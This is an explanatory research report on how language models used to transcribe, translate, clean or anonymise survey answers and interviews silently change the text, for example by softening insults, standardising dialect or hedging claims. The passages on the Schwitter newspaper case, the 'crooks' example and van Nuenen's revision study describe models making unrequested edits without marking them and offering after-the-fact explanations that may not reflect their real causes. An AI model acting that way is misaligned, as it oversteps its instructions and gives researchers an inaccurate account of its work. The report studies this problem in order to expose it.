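# Silent value-laden edits by language models in the processing of research texts

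## Research texts and the language models that now process them

Social scientists and linguists study texts that other people produced, such as survey answers, interviews, political speeches, social media posts and old newspapers. Before analysis, someone usually has to type them up, translate them, correct the spelling or remove the names. In the past few years, researchers have begun using large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, for this work. The models sometimes make changes nobody asked for, such as making a rude answer more polite. A change like this is a silent edit if it is not noted in either the output or the study's records.

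In this report, "source text" means the original words of a respondent, speaker or author, and "transformed text" means the version a model returns.

### From an answer to a number

In an invented case, a polling team phones people in several countries and asks about their local hospital. A woman in Mexico answers in Spanish, with a couple of false starts, that Dr Ramírez is a useless bastard and that nobody at the San Pedro clinic lifts a finger. The team wants to measure how hostile patients are toward medical staff. Hostility is the construct, meaning the property being measured. Nobody can observe it directly, so the team has to decide what counts as hostility and what in an answer would show it. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) lists ideology, emotion and sentiment as other constructs, and points out that these choices leave room for error and disagreement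 whatever instrument is used.

Her answer reaches the team as a recording, which must first be transcribed. Speech recognition software already does much of this work. *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet for Qualitative Research in Software Engineering* (2026) suggests that transcription may be where generative AI has affected qualitative research most, and calls this use relatively uncontroversial. Linguists have their own tools, such as the one Barrett, Wynn and colleagues (2025) built in *Autoscribe*, which turns recordings of two-person conversations into time-aligned transcripts and reduces the working time needed. Some teams still check everything. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026), an interview study, the first author ran the speech model on their own computer and then corrected each transcript against the audio, looking especially for mistakes that changed the meaning.

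If the woman had filled in a web form, she would have typed the answer herself, possibly with a language model's help. In *Generative AI meets open-ended survey responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of participants recruited from a popular online platform said they used a language model to help them answer open questions. This is a separate problem of data collection, but it means that a source text can contain a model's wording before the research team has touched it.

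Translation comes next, because the team's coders read English. Software can now do this step automatically. *Recent Updates*, from the survey software company SmartSurvey, describes a setting that translates open answers as they come in. The translations then appear in the results tables and data exports, and the word clouds use them by default.

Then someone cleans the text by dropping the false starts and adding punctuation. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) lists translating and cleaning interviews among the tasks researchers have given to models. The names Dr Ramírez and San Pedro must also be removed, since they could identify the respondent or the doctor. A model can do this too, but not every team uses one for it. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) reports using automated transcription and translation, and a language model to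 extract information from group discussions, but identifying details were removed by hand before the model received the transcripts.

Finally, a coder applies the codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for using them, and rates the answer 3 on a hostility scale from 0 to 3. The rating goes into a table beside the woman's age and country. By then, software may have processed her answer at five points, and the person who runs the regression may never see the original Spanish.

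In that last step, coding, the model labels a text with a category or a score and leaves the text unchanged, whereas a model that processes a text returns a new one that is used in place of the original. A third use is simulating respondents, where the model makes up answers for people nobody interviewed. Pew Research Center, the American polling organisation, lets AI tools help sort open-ended answers into categories but refuses to create synthetic public opinion.

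Most of the methodological debate so far concerns labelling and simulation. Desai and colleagues reviewed 2,143 papers from leading social science journals and found 27 that prompted a model to measure a social concept. Those papers included 50 such tasks, of which 47 were labelling and three were simulation. The criteria covered only quantitative measurements, so the review would have missed a paper that used a model only to translate its interviews. In *More Parameters Than Populations*, Buskirk, Keusch and colleagues (2025) reviewed 189 papers on language models in survey research and found the applied work concentrated in questionnaire development, synthetic respondents and text classification.

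Researchers mostly validate a model's labels by comparing them with labels from human coders. This comparison does not validate the model's processing of the text, because coders who read the transformed text can agree perfectly with the model about words the respondent never used.

### How a language model produces text

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until a stopping rule ends the run. Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) explain the process in roughly these terms in *Generative AI in Sociological Research*. When a researcher asks for an English translation of a Spanish answer, the request and the answer form the prompt, and the translation is the model's continuation of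 it.

Developers build these models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model is fluent but makes a poor assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that it reproduces the patterns of its training data indiscriminately, including toxic ones. Post-training makes the model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model continues to learn next-token prediction, but on examples that pair an instruction with a good response.

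The next stage of training uses human preferences. People rank several answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which answer people would favour, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview written for engineers, also describes a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no reward model. Both methods aim, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), to bring the model's output into line with what appeals to people or with the goals of a particular task. That aim makes sense for a chatbot, but it is less obviously what a researcher wants from a program that has to pass on an angry answer intact.

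### Rules and rewriting

Older tools do the same jobs by changing or marking only specific parts of a text. Suppose the polling team writes a script that replaces every surname on a list with a placeholder. The script turns "Dr Ramírez" into "Dr [NAME]" and leaves every other character where it was. It misses the misspelling "Ramires" and wrongly blanks out the name of a Ramírez Street. But it changes only what its rule matches and makes the same mistakes every time, so anyone who reads the rule can work out where to look for them. Named-entity recognisers, which find names statistically without needing a list, are harder to predict, but they too only mark parts of the existing text.

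A generative model asked to "take out the names" writes the whole text again from the first word, including the parts that look untouched. It usually reproduces those parts correctly, but it predicts every word afresh, so any word can change. The risk of a change grows with the length of the text. If a model copied each word correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would reproduce a 1,000-word interview without error only about 37% of the time. Both assumptions are illustrative, and real errors probably cluster around particular kinds of wording, which is worse for a researcher.

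The output can also differ from one run to the next. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, contrast generative models with encoders, an older family of language models that researchers train to classify texts. Once the researcher has fixed the random seed and the computing environment, an encoder gives the same output for the same input, but a generative model may not, so a second run of the same cleaning job can yield a slightly different corpus.

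Coding agents, which write and run analysis code on their own, complicate the contrast. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, describes how an agent such as Claude Code, given one request about education and political participation, can load the dataset, clean it, run the regressions and save the tables. If the researcher has not specified which model to fit, the agent guesses, usually correctly. The same request may lead an agent to clean a column of survey answers with a script, which leaves the researcher a rule she can read, or with a language model, which does not.

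### The case for using a model

One good reason researchers put up with this is scale. Pew Research Center's *The pros and cons of using professional translators vs. Google Translate* describes a survey about where people find meaning in life, which drew nearly 19,000 open answers from 17 societies in 12 languages, more than 11,000 of them not in English. Few organisations have staff who can read all of those languages. Full professional translation would have been expensive and slow, because a translator and then a researcher would have had to read every answer. Pew instead paid a translation firm to code the answers in their original languages, at about a quarter of the price. Its own researchers gave up control over how the firm applied the codebook, and they relied on full translations of a random 10% of the answers to check the coding. A team with less money might well have left out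 the non-English answers, but machine translation lets such a team include them.

Another reason to use language models is that some texts are in too poor a condition for older tools. Schwitter (2025), in *Using large language models for preprocessing and information extraction from unstructured text*, wanted to extract the names of brides and grooms from American newspapers of 1861. Optical character recognition, the software that turns a scanned page into text, had left the wedding notices full of errors. "Miss" can come out as "Mlss", line breaks split words, and the notices phrase the same event in many ways, so neither search patterns nor named-entity recognisers work well. Schwitter told Command R+, a Cohere model with downloadable weights, that it was an expert in such errors and asked it to correct four excerpts. In a second prompt, Schwitter asked for a table of the couples' names.

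Most of the result is impressive. The model turned one barely legible notice into readable prose, including its jokes about the wedding cake. But the scanned text of another notice named the bride as "8aiiaii Vincent", and the model changed the first name to "Sallie". Schwitter checked the image of the page and found that the name was Sarah. "Sallie" then went into the table of names, where it looks as reliable as the names the model got right.

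Comparing the excerpts reveals smaller changes. The scan of the same notice gives the date as "July L'-tli", and the model wrote July 15th, though no legible text establishes the day. In an advertising notice, the model changed "alt other advertiaevaenui" (presumably "all other advertisements") to "regular advertising rates", which is sensible but not what the newspaper printed. In the table of names, it expanded "Geo." to "George" but left "Jas." as it was. These changes matter little for a list of marriages, but they would matter to someone studying how newspapers of the time abbreviated names.

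Schwitter concludes that the improvement in quality is undeniable, that correcting errors always introduces a few new ones, and that researchers must validate the output. This seems right. She also argues that models do best with narrow instructions, and that clear, well-defined tasks make the results reproducible and simple to validate. But in her own example, the instruction "Correct this text" is about as narrow as instructions get, and catching "Sallie" still required checking the scanned page. Command R+ dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable, so they would probably make fewer such errors. However, any model has to guess if it sees only "8aiiaii", and a better model's wrong guesses will look more plausible.

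### How common these uses are

Surveys show wide and growing use of AI among researchers, but they provide little data on its use for processing research texts. Alvero and colleagues surveyed 433 authors from 50 sociology journals and their collaborators between January and June 2025. Writing help was the most common use, and most respondents did not use generative AI at any stage of their research. For analysis, 13.6% of scholars who do not use computational methods used it, compared with 21.9% of those who do, and some of the latter group's use was for help with programming. Only 4.5% agreed that the outputs can be trusted. One respondent likened the tools to a mediocre research assistant, fit for "simple things I can easily check". A cleaned transcript is harder to check than it may seem, because the researcher has to read it alongside the source text.

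Later surveys of different populations report higher numbers. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) covers 1,260 quantitative social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026. Of these, 81% had used generative AI in their research and 20% regularly used coding agents, mostly for writing analysis code and editing prose. Anthropic, which makes Claude, recruited the respondents for a study that offered access to Claude accounts, so enthusiasts are probably over-represented.

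The closest figure on text work comes from the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management (APPAM), an American society of policy researchers. Its *2026 AI Survey* (2026) drew 322 responses in April and May. APPAM's *AI Survey Questions and Results* reports that 46% of respondents had used AI for qualitative or text analysis in the past year, 38% had not, and 16% do no such analysis, so more than half of those who do it had used AI. The question does not separate labelling and summarising from tasks that rewrite a text, and people interested in AI were presumably more likely to answer.

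Published papers suggest much lower use of generative AI. *GenAI Is No Silver Bullet* searched for qualitative studies at three computing conferences. At CSCW, which covers computer-supported cooperative work, seven papers reported substantive use of generative AI for qualitative analysis, 3% of those that met the screening criteria. No papers at the two software engineering conferences did. Part of the gap may be due to unreported use. Atlas.ti and MaxQDA, two standard programs for coding interviews, now include generative AI features, and readers can't tell whether anyone switched them on from a methods section that names only the program. Use may also go unreported when survey software translates answers as they arrive, because a researcher who downloads the export may not think of this as using a language model.

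## What makes an edit silent and value-laden

A model's edit to a research text can be silent, so that nobody finds out about it, and it can be value-laden, bringing the text closer to someone's idea of how people ought to talk. Either problem can occur without the other. If a model reads an illegible date as July 15th, the change is easy to miss, but no norm favours that date. A newspaper that prints an interview with the note "edited for grammar" applies a norm but discloses the edit.

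### Silent

An edit is silent if the task did not ask for it, nothing in the output marks it, and the study's records do not mention it.

It can be hard to tell whether a task asked for a change. "Correct the spelling" is clear enough, but "clean this up" could mean removing the "ums", correcting the grammar as well, or even taking out the swearing. Almost any change could pass as requested under such an instruction, so it is safer to count a change as requested only if the instruction names that kind of change. This rule is strict, since many researchers who write "clean this up" would welcome better grammar, but they would still want to know that the model had supplied it.

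It is simpler to tell whether an edit is marked. A placeholder such as [NAME] shows the reader that something is missing, but a mild word substituted for a harsh one looks like the respondent's own word.

If a methods section mentions only that a language model cleaned the transcripts, readers can't tell what the model changed. Technical terms may not help either. Davidson's *Transcription* (2009), a review of thirty years of writing on the subject, shows that researchers use "naturalized" in opposite senses. Some use it for a transcript that follows the conventions of writing, and others for one that keeps every stutter and pause. A reader who learns only that a team produced naturalized transcripts can't tell whether the hesitations are still there.

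An edit is still silent if the source text is kept, but someone can discover it later. In a 1996 conference paper, the linguist Mary Bucholtz quoted a teenager she calls Fred as declaring, in one confident, unbroken speech, that she and her friends were nerds and proud of it. Bucholtz (2007) recounts in *Variation in transcription* that she went back to the recording years later and was horrified. She had left out her own questions and laughter, which had prompted much of the speech. She had also dropped Fred's "I don't know, maybe", and the "Mostly" that followed the claim about good grades. The transcript had no ellipses to show that anything was missing, so her edits were as silent as any a language model could make.

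### Value-laden

An edit is value-laden if it moves a text toward a norm about what is polite, proper, fair, neutral or correct, whether or not the model has a motive for it. For example, if a model's edits move dialect toward the standard language and rarely away from it, they are value-laden even if the model does not disapprove of dialect.

It usually takes many changes to show a direction. O'Connell and Kowal, in a book chapter also called *Transcription*, compared six sets of German recordings with transcripts that other people had made for their own purposes. Speakers often shorten "ist" (is) to "is'". The transcribers nearly always wrote the short form out in full, but never shortened the full form. Careless typing would have produced some errors both ways. The same test works for a model's edits. If a change and its reverse turn up about equally often, the edits are probably noise.

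The definition is broad enough to include correcting "teh" to "the". That edit is value-laden because correct spelling is a norm, and it would remove data that a researcher studying how children learn to spell needs. Whether such an edit does harm depends on the construct being studied.

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, the philosopher of science Alexandrova calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it makes an empirical claim about a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. For example, nobody can test whether long commutes go with lower well-being without deciding what it is for a life to go well. She argues that science should keep such claims anyway. Measuring hostility seems to require a similar judgement, because a codebook has to separate hostile remarks from merely blunt ones. But the researchers wrote the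 codebook themselves and can defend it. If a model softens the answers before they are coded, it adds a second judgement about acceptable speech that the researchers never made.

Writing about well-being research, Alexandrova warns of two dangers in mixed claims, inattention and imposition. Scientists are inattentive when they fail to notice the value judgements they are making, and they impose when they build in a standard that the people under study have good reason to reject. Both dangers also apply to edited texts. Inattention is close to what "silent" means here. Imposition can occur when a model corrects a dialect speaker's grammar, since the speaker may well reject the idea that it was wrong.

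### One answer, four edits

Suppose a survey asks people what they think of politics, and one respondent writes, "Them politicians don't do nothing for us, they're all crooks." The research team tells a model to remove names and correct spelling mistakes. The sentence contains neither, so the model should return it unchanged. If the model instead returns a slightly different sentence without comment, and the team keeps no log of changes, the edit is silent, whatever its content.

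The model might apply the norm of standard written English and change the sentence to "Those politicians don't do anything for us, they're all crooks." A study of trust in politicians would lose almost nothing, since a coder would presumably give both versions the same score. But the edited sentence would be useless to a linguist who counts double negatives or uses of "them" in place of "those", or to a sociologist who wants to know whether people with little schooling sound different when they talk about politics.

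Replacing "crooks" with "dishonest" softens the answer, following a norm of politeness. It also changes the accusation, because a crook steals or cheats, while a dishonest person may only tell lies. Software that sorts answers into positive and negative would still classify this one as negative, but its rating on a hostility scale from 0 to 3 could drop from 3 to 2, and a study of perceived corruption would lose the evidence that this respondent thinks politicians are criminals.

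Changing "all" to "many" is a smaller edit but probably a worse one. "Many of them are crooks" keeps the insult, so politeness can't explain the edit, and the rest of the sentence can stay in dialect. The edit instead applies a norm of fairness, that one shouldn't condemn a whole group for what some members do. This is especially damaging to research on populism, because the belief that the entire political class is corrupt is a large part of what such studies try to measure. The respondent may have been exaggerating, but whether to read "all" literally is the researcher's decision, and she can't make it if the word has been removed.

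Adding "I feel that" removes none of the speaker's words, but it turns an accusation into a statement about the speaker's feelings. This fits a norm of neutrality under which contested claims should appear as opinions. It is the least clear of the four cases, because people often say "I feel that" and one instance could be chance. The case for calling the edit value-laden would be much stronger if a model added the phrase to complaints about politicians but never to praise for the local school. The edit would damage a study of how certain people are of their political views, and it would distort any automated count of first-person pronouns or words about feelings. Bucholtz's first transcript of Fred had the opposite fault, since it removed hedges and made the speaker sound surer than she was.

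### Neighbouring problems

Some other problems that can arise when a model handles research texts superficially resemble silent value-laden edits.

Silent value-laden edits are most often confused with plain mistakes. O'Connell and Kowal cite a court transcript in which "male in extremis", meaning a man at the point of death, became "male, an extremist". The error is serious and unmarked, but it is not value-laden because it follows no norm. The distinction is sometimes unclear. A model that took the double negative in the invented answer literally would report that politicians do something for us. This is a misreading, but it could affect only the answers of people who use double negatives, so it would still distort comparisons between groups.

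Invented content is material with no basis in the source text, such as a sentence in which the respondent complains about bribes. Not all of it leans toward a norm, but the added "I feel that", a small invention, does. Simulated respondents are entirely invented, and *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* (Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski, 2024) challenges some of the assumptions behind their use. But researchers who use them know that no respondent wrote the words, and the dispute is about whether such data can tell us anything about people.

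An open refusal is value-laden but not silent. If a model declines to process an answer because of its language, the team can see the gap, count the refusals and process those answers by hand. If the model instead drops the offending sentence and returns the rest without saying so, the edit is silent. Requested edits are not silent. A team that asks for standard English may have made a poor choice for its research question, but if it reports the request, readers can judge that for themselves.

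Respondents' own use of models is harder to classify. *Generative AI meets open-ended survey responses*, by Zhang, Xu and Alvero, found that 34% of an online sample reported such use. It also compared model-written answers with human answers from three surveys that predate ChatGPT. The models' answers were more alike and more positive, especially when they described social groups. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024) reports that the human answers were more concrete and emotional and contained more dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans.

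This looks a lot like softening and could bias a survey in the same direction, but here the respondent chose to submit the text. Zulkey reports that the most common reason people gave for using a model was that they wanted help expressing their thoughts. Xu distinguishes using a model to sharpen a view one already holds from borrowing a generic view, and finds the borrowing more worrying. When a model sharpens an existing view, the polished answer may even be closer to what the respondent meant. The research team can't tell the two apart, because it has no earlier version to compare. People who were new to the survey platform, or who identified as male, Black, Republican or college-educated, were more likely to report using a model. The team can at least discover a silent edit by its own model, provided it has kept what the respondent sent.

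### Do human editors do the same?

Anyone who has worked with transcripts or translations will have an objection by now. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can turn speech into writing, or one language into another, without choosing what to keep and how to put it.
2. Those choices follow norms, and the people who make them often neither notice nor record them.
3. Social scientists have worked with such texts for decades and learned a great deal from them.
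4. A model's choices differ from a person's in no way that matters for measurement.

If all of this is true, language models have added nothing new.

The claim that choice is unavoidable is very well supported. Elinor Ochs, who studied how children learn to talk, argued in 1979 that transcription is selective and that the selection reflects the researcher's theory. Davidson's review describes this claim as still unrefuted thirty years later. Ochs also thought selection was useful, since a transcript with every detail is hard to read. Page layout also involves a choice. People who read from left to right tend to give priority to whoever appears on the left, so Ochs suggested putting the child's words there and the adult's on the right.

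Human editors also follow norms that they don't announce. Bucholtz (2000) writes in *The politics of transcription* that "all transcripts take sides", and her examples are at least as bad as the invented edits above. One is a newspaper's transcript of a radio discussion held after the Los Angeles unrest of 1992. A Black panellist spoke African American Vernacular English for part of the discussion. The newspaper changed his "police always messing with me" to "police are always messing with me", and cut more than sixty lines from the middle of his argument, which made it seem to jump from point to point. But it kept his "ain't", even though he went on to say "it's not going to go away". When Bucholtz rang the copy editor, he or she explained that the staff try to turn "broken English" into "the best English possible". A transcript looks like a verbatim record, so readers had no reason to suspect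 these changes.

Bucholtz's other main example is a police interrogation. The official transcript gave the officer the standard "you've got to" but left the suspect with "you got to". It also marked several remarks as unintelligible in which Bucholtz heard the officer bargaining for a confession. She doubts that the transcriber meant to favour the police.

Davidson found that writers on transcription had complained throughout those thirty years that their colleagues paid it too little attention. Researchers have tolerated human editing for decades, but that doesn't show it did no harm. One could fully accept the parallel with human editors and conclude that older studies deserve more suspicion.

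The dispute is over whether a model's choices differ from a person's in ways that matter. There are three reasons to think they do, some with stronger evidence than others.

A single model may apply one set of norms to a whole corpus, whereas human transcribers vary. In O'Connell and Kowal's six sets of recordings, the share of spoken syllables that reached the page ranged from 82% to 100%, and the transcribers' purpose made a large difference. Those who wanted well-formed sentences left out every "äh", the German "uh", while two students instructed to be exact wrote "is'" every time they heard it. If ten people transcribe a set of interviews and two of them tone down the insults, a comparison between transcribers might expose it. With one model, there is no other transcriber to compare. But it is a conjecture that a model's norms hold steady from the first text to the last, and its output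 can change between runs. Variation among people doesn't guarantee that their errors cancel out either, because most of those German transcribers erred in the same direction. Uniformity could even help, because a bias that affected every answer equally would leave comparisons between respondents more or less intact, though there is little reason to expect a model's edits to affect everyone equally.

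Another reason is that a model leaves no account of its choices. A researcher who asks for a cleaned text ordinarily gets only that, with no list of changes. She can ask for a list, but the model generates that too, and someone has to check it against the source. She can also ask afterwards why "crooks" became "dishonest". The reply will probably sound sensible, but it is newly generated text and may not describe what produced the edit. Bucholtz, by contrast, could telephone the copy editor and learn what the policy was. This advantage of human editors is limited, because the policy did not explain the surviving "ain't", and Bucholtz stresses that transcribers make many choices without being aware of them.

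The last reason is that many studies may use the same model. If two teams measure populism in different countries and the same model has changed "all" to "many" in both sets of answers, their results will agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation. The reasoning is sound, but how often this happens is conjecture, because surveys show that many researchers use these tools but not which model processed which corpus. This problem has human precedents on a smaller scale. The interrogation transcript came from a commercial service that often worked for the same police department, so any habits its transcribers had would have appeared in case after case.

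The objection is therefore partly right. Silent, value-laden editing existed before language models, and it is unfair to judge them against a perfect copy if the realistic alternative is a tired research assistant. An experiment that compares a model's output only with the source text can show that the model changes things, but not that a person would have changed less. Still, it follows that nothing is new only if human and machine editing are alike in every respect that matters, and they differ in whether anyone can be asked to explain a choice.

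Everyone edits by some norm, but that does not mean researchers can ignore the norms. Bucholtz gives up on neutrality and instead asks transcribers to take responsibility by stating their choices in print and working from the recordings wherever possible. Alexandrova reaches a similar position. She rejects the proposal that scientists should confine themselves to facts and leave value judgements to philosophers or the public, partly because such judgements keep coming up throughout a study, down to small practical decisions about procedure, which would include cleaning the answers.

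She proposes three rules for mixed claims. Scientists should make their value judgements explicit, check whether a finding still holds when people disagree about the values, and, if it does not, consult the people concerned. For an edited corpus, the second rule would mean checking whether the result also holds in the source texts. Consultation is the hardest rule to follow with thousands of anonymous respondents, though a team could show a few dozen edited answers to people who speak the same dialect. Bucholtz also recommends asking the speakers, and regretted never asking the suspect in the interrogation case whether the transcript she had made was right.

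## Why models edit toward particular norms

Models may edit toward particular norms for three main reasons, all of which could contribute to the same edit. A model may shift text toward wording that was common in its training text. Post-training may reward polite, clear and balanced text. And an instruction such as "clean this up" may leave the model to fill in a norm that the researcher never stated.

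### Likely wording

Suppose a researcher asks a model to correct the spelling in the invented answer "Them politicians don't do nothing for us", and the model has written as far as "don't do". In its training text, "anything" follows those words far more often than "nothing", say 20 times as often. But the model has also learned that the output of such a task mostly repeats the source, which contains "nothing". Say this favours the source's word by 200 to 1. The combined odds are then 200 to 20, or 10 to 1, in favour of "nothing", so the model assigns it a probability of about 91% and "anything" about 9%.

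If another respondent wrote "don't do anything", both influences favour "anything", and the combined odds are 4,000 to 1. A program that draws words at random according to their probabilities would standardise one double negative in 11, but would introduce one only about once in 4,000 answers. The figures are invented, and a real model's calculation doesn't split so neatly into two influences, but they show how edits can go almost entirely in one direction even if nothing in the training penalised dialect. A program set to always choose the most probable word would leave every "nothing" here alone, and would replace only words that the context disfavours by more than 200 to 1.

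The same pull should show up in tasks with only one right answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would do better on such tasks when the right answer was a likely piece of text, and tested this with simple ciphers, among other things. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

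GPT-4 is an old model, but some recent models do something similar when they copy text. For *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 web documents, turned the documents into clean, fully legible page images and asked 15 systems to extract the text. When they scrambled the inner letters of English words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", traditional character recognition never restored the original word. Qwen3.5-4B, a small general-purpose model, restored 27% of the scrambled words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model specialised for reading documents, restored 59%. In one model, errors on the undamaged words also rose to about seven times their usual rate.

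However, Gemini-3-Flash restored none of the scrambled words, although it is a general-purpose model and "standard" presumably appeared as often in its training data as in the others'. So training can overcome a model's tendency to replace improbable text with likelier wording.

### What post-training rewards

Reward models presumably learn to score rude or garbled answers low, because the people who rank answers dislike them. A model trained to score well should produce fewer such answers, including when it is asked to pass on someone else's rude text.

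The most direct evidence concerns dialect. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) used rule-based programs to turn 1,843 chatbot exchanges into African American Language (also called African American Vernacular English) and scored both versions with 17 reward models. All 17 scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The models also scored mainstream replies above dialect replies when the prompt was in dialect, which resembles a model cleaning up a dialect speaker's interview transcript.

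The result is weaker for dialect written by people. On 2,365 such texts, mostly tweets, paired with human translations into mainstream English, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts came without a prompt, which is unusual input for a reward model. But student raters who spoke the dialect gave output similar to the machine-made dialect only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may partly have been marking down clumsy imitation.

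Post-training changes how models write. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings from news articles, essays, fiction and other genres. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. The post-trained continuations also shared shorter runs of words with a large collection of pre-2023 human text than the base models' did. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) likewise found that base models came closest to human texts in style. Models have much more freedom when continuing a text than when editing one, so the effect on an edited survey answer is probably smaller than these gaps suggest.

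These findings complicate the likelihood explanation because, after post-training, the wording a model is most likely to produce no longer depends only on how common it is in human writing. The two explanations may also reinforce each other. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of model-written fiction, cites research arguing that the people who rate answers systematically prefer familiar text.

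Post-training doesn't always make prose smoother, though. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) suggests that supervised fine-tuning on translation makes models translate too literally and lose fluency they already had.

### Instructions that leave the norm open

When an instruction such as "clean" or "improve" doesn't specify a norm, the model may choose one without telling the researcher. Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *We're Cooked!* by asking eight models to translate recipes into the language of the "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour", without naming the language. The models often chose one themselves, and apart from English it was usually Russian. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification most often, and Qwen 3.7 Plus was the least likely to explain its choice. Few researchers will send such a request, but "clean this interview"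 also doesn't tell the model which norm to apply.

If vague instructions are the cause, more specific ones should help. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories under three instructions. When asked to "improve" a story while preserving its meaning, the models cut contractions by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9% on average, and used more than four times as many dashes. Each of the 13 style features in the study moved in the same direction in all three models.

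The models changed the story about as much when asked to "rewrite" it as when asked to "improve" it (an average of 1.16 and 1.11 standard deviations, respectively), so they did not need an evaluative word to apply a norm. When they were asked to improve the story but preserve "the author's voice and emotional tone", the average change fell by about a third, to 0.76, and most features still moved in the same direction. The added instruction worked well for contractions, which even became slightly more common with GPT-5.4 and Claude, but it barely affected the changes to first-person pronouns.

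I don't think the numbers support a claim as precise as "vague instructions explain about a third of the effect", because "voice" is itself vague and the instruction still asked for improvement.

The stories are also evidence against the simplest form of the likelihood explanation. Revision made their vocabulary more varied and their words longer, whereas only replacing rare words with common ones should have made the vocabulary plainer. But the revised stories were more predictable overall when van Nuenen measured them with GPT-2, an older language model, so the likelihood explanation may still hold for whole passages.

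### Pretraining or post-training?

Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers about where political leanings enter a model. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, point to pretraining. They measured perplexity, which is based on the probability P(t) that a model assigns to a text t of L tokens:

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t))

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Some researchers argue that a politically fair model should predict every party's texts equally well.

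One study tested five base models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and the instruction-tuned version of each, on party programmes, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches in a total of 37 languages. For the programmes, it ranked five party families in each of ten languages by how well the models predicted their texts, after matching the texts for length. The ranking used a measure closely related to perplexity that counts characters instead of tokens. A family that came last in every language would score 0, one that always came first would score 4, and a model that favoured no family would give each a 2. Social democrats scored between 3.0 and 3.3, depending on the model, while nationalist and radical-right parties scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

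In the European Parliament results, perplexity doesn't rise or fall steadily from left to right. The largest base model, Llama-3.1-70B, had a perplexity of 17.7 for the social democrats and 17.8 for the centre-right European People's Party, but about 21 for the greens and the liberals and 21.7 for members outside any group. Distance from the political mainstream can't fully explain the differences either, since Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group on the right, scored 17.9.

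Instruction tuning hardly changed this order. Across the eight parliamentary groups, the perplexities of the base and tuned versions correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. Tuned models also tended to translate a group's text worse when their base versions assigned it higher perplexity, with rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.95. The translation quality scores came from Lerner and Yvon's earlier study of European Parliament translations. They conclude that political fairness stems from pretraining and that instruction tuning barely affects it.

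With only eight groups, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only half of these correlations do. A more basic limit is that the quality scores compare a model's translation with a human one, so a low score could reflect awkward phrasing or plain mistakes rather than value-laden changes such as softened accusations. The near-perfect correlation between base and tuned versions also doesn't rule out a change that affected every party. If post-training made every speech equally polite, the parties could keep the same order.

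Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, point to post-training. They gave seven base models and their chat versions short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and had them choose which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral on China. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed most, from roughly even between China and other countries in its base version to favouring China by odds of about 18 to 1 in its chat version.

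In six of the seven model families, post-training moved the model in the direction one might expect from its developer's country, with the Western models moving away from China. That result could easily be chance (p = 0.125), though a test that also uses the size of the shifts gives p = 0.032. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have exposed a leaning that the base model already had but that their multiple-choice test could not detect.

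The two conclusions conflict as general claims about political bias, but the measurements are compatible, because a model can predict nationalist speeches badly and still have any leaning about China. Perplexity measures how easily a model reproduces a text, while the forced choice shows how it judges when it has to choose. Both matter for editing, because a model might garble a nationalist's speech if the wording is improbable, and might change "invaded" to "entered" if it has a leaning about the country involved.

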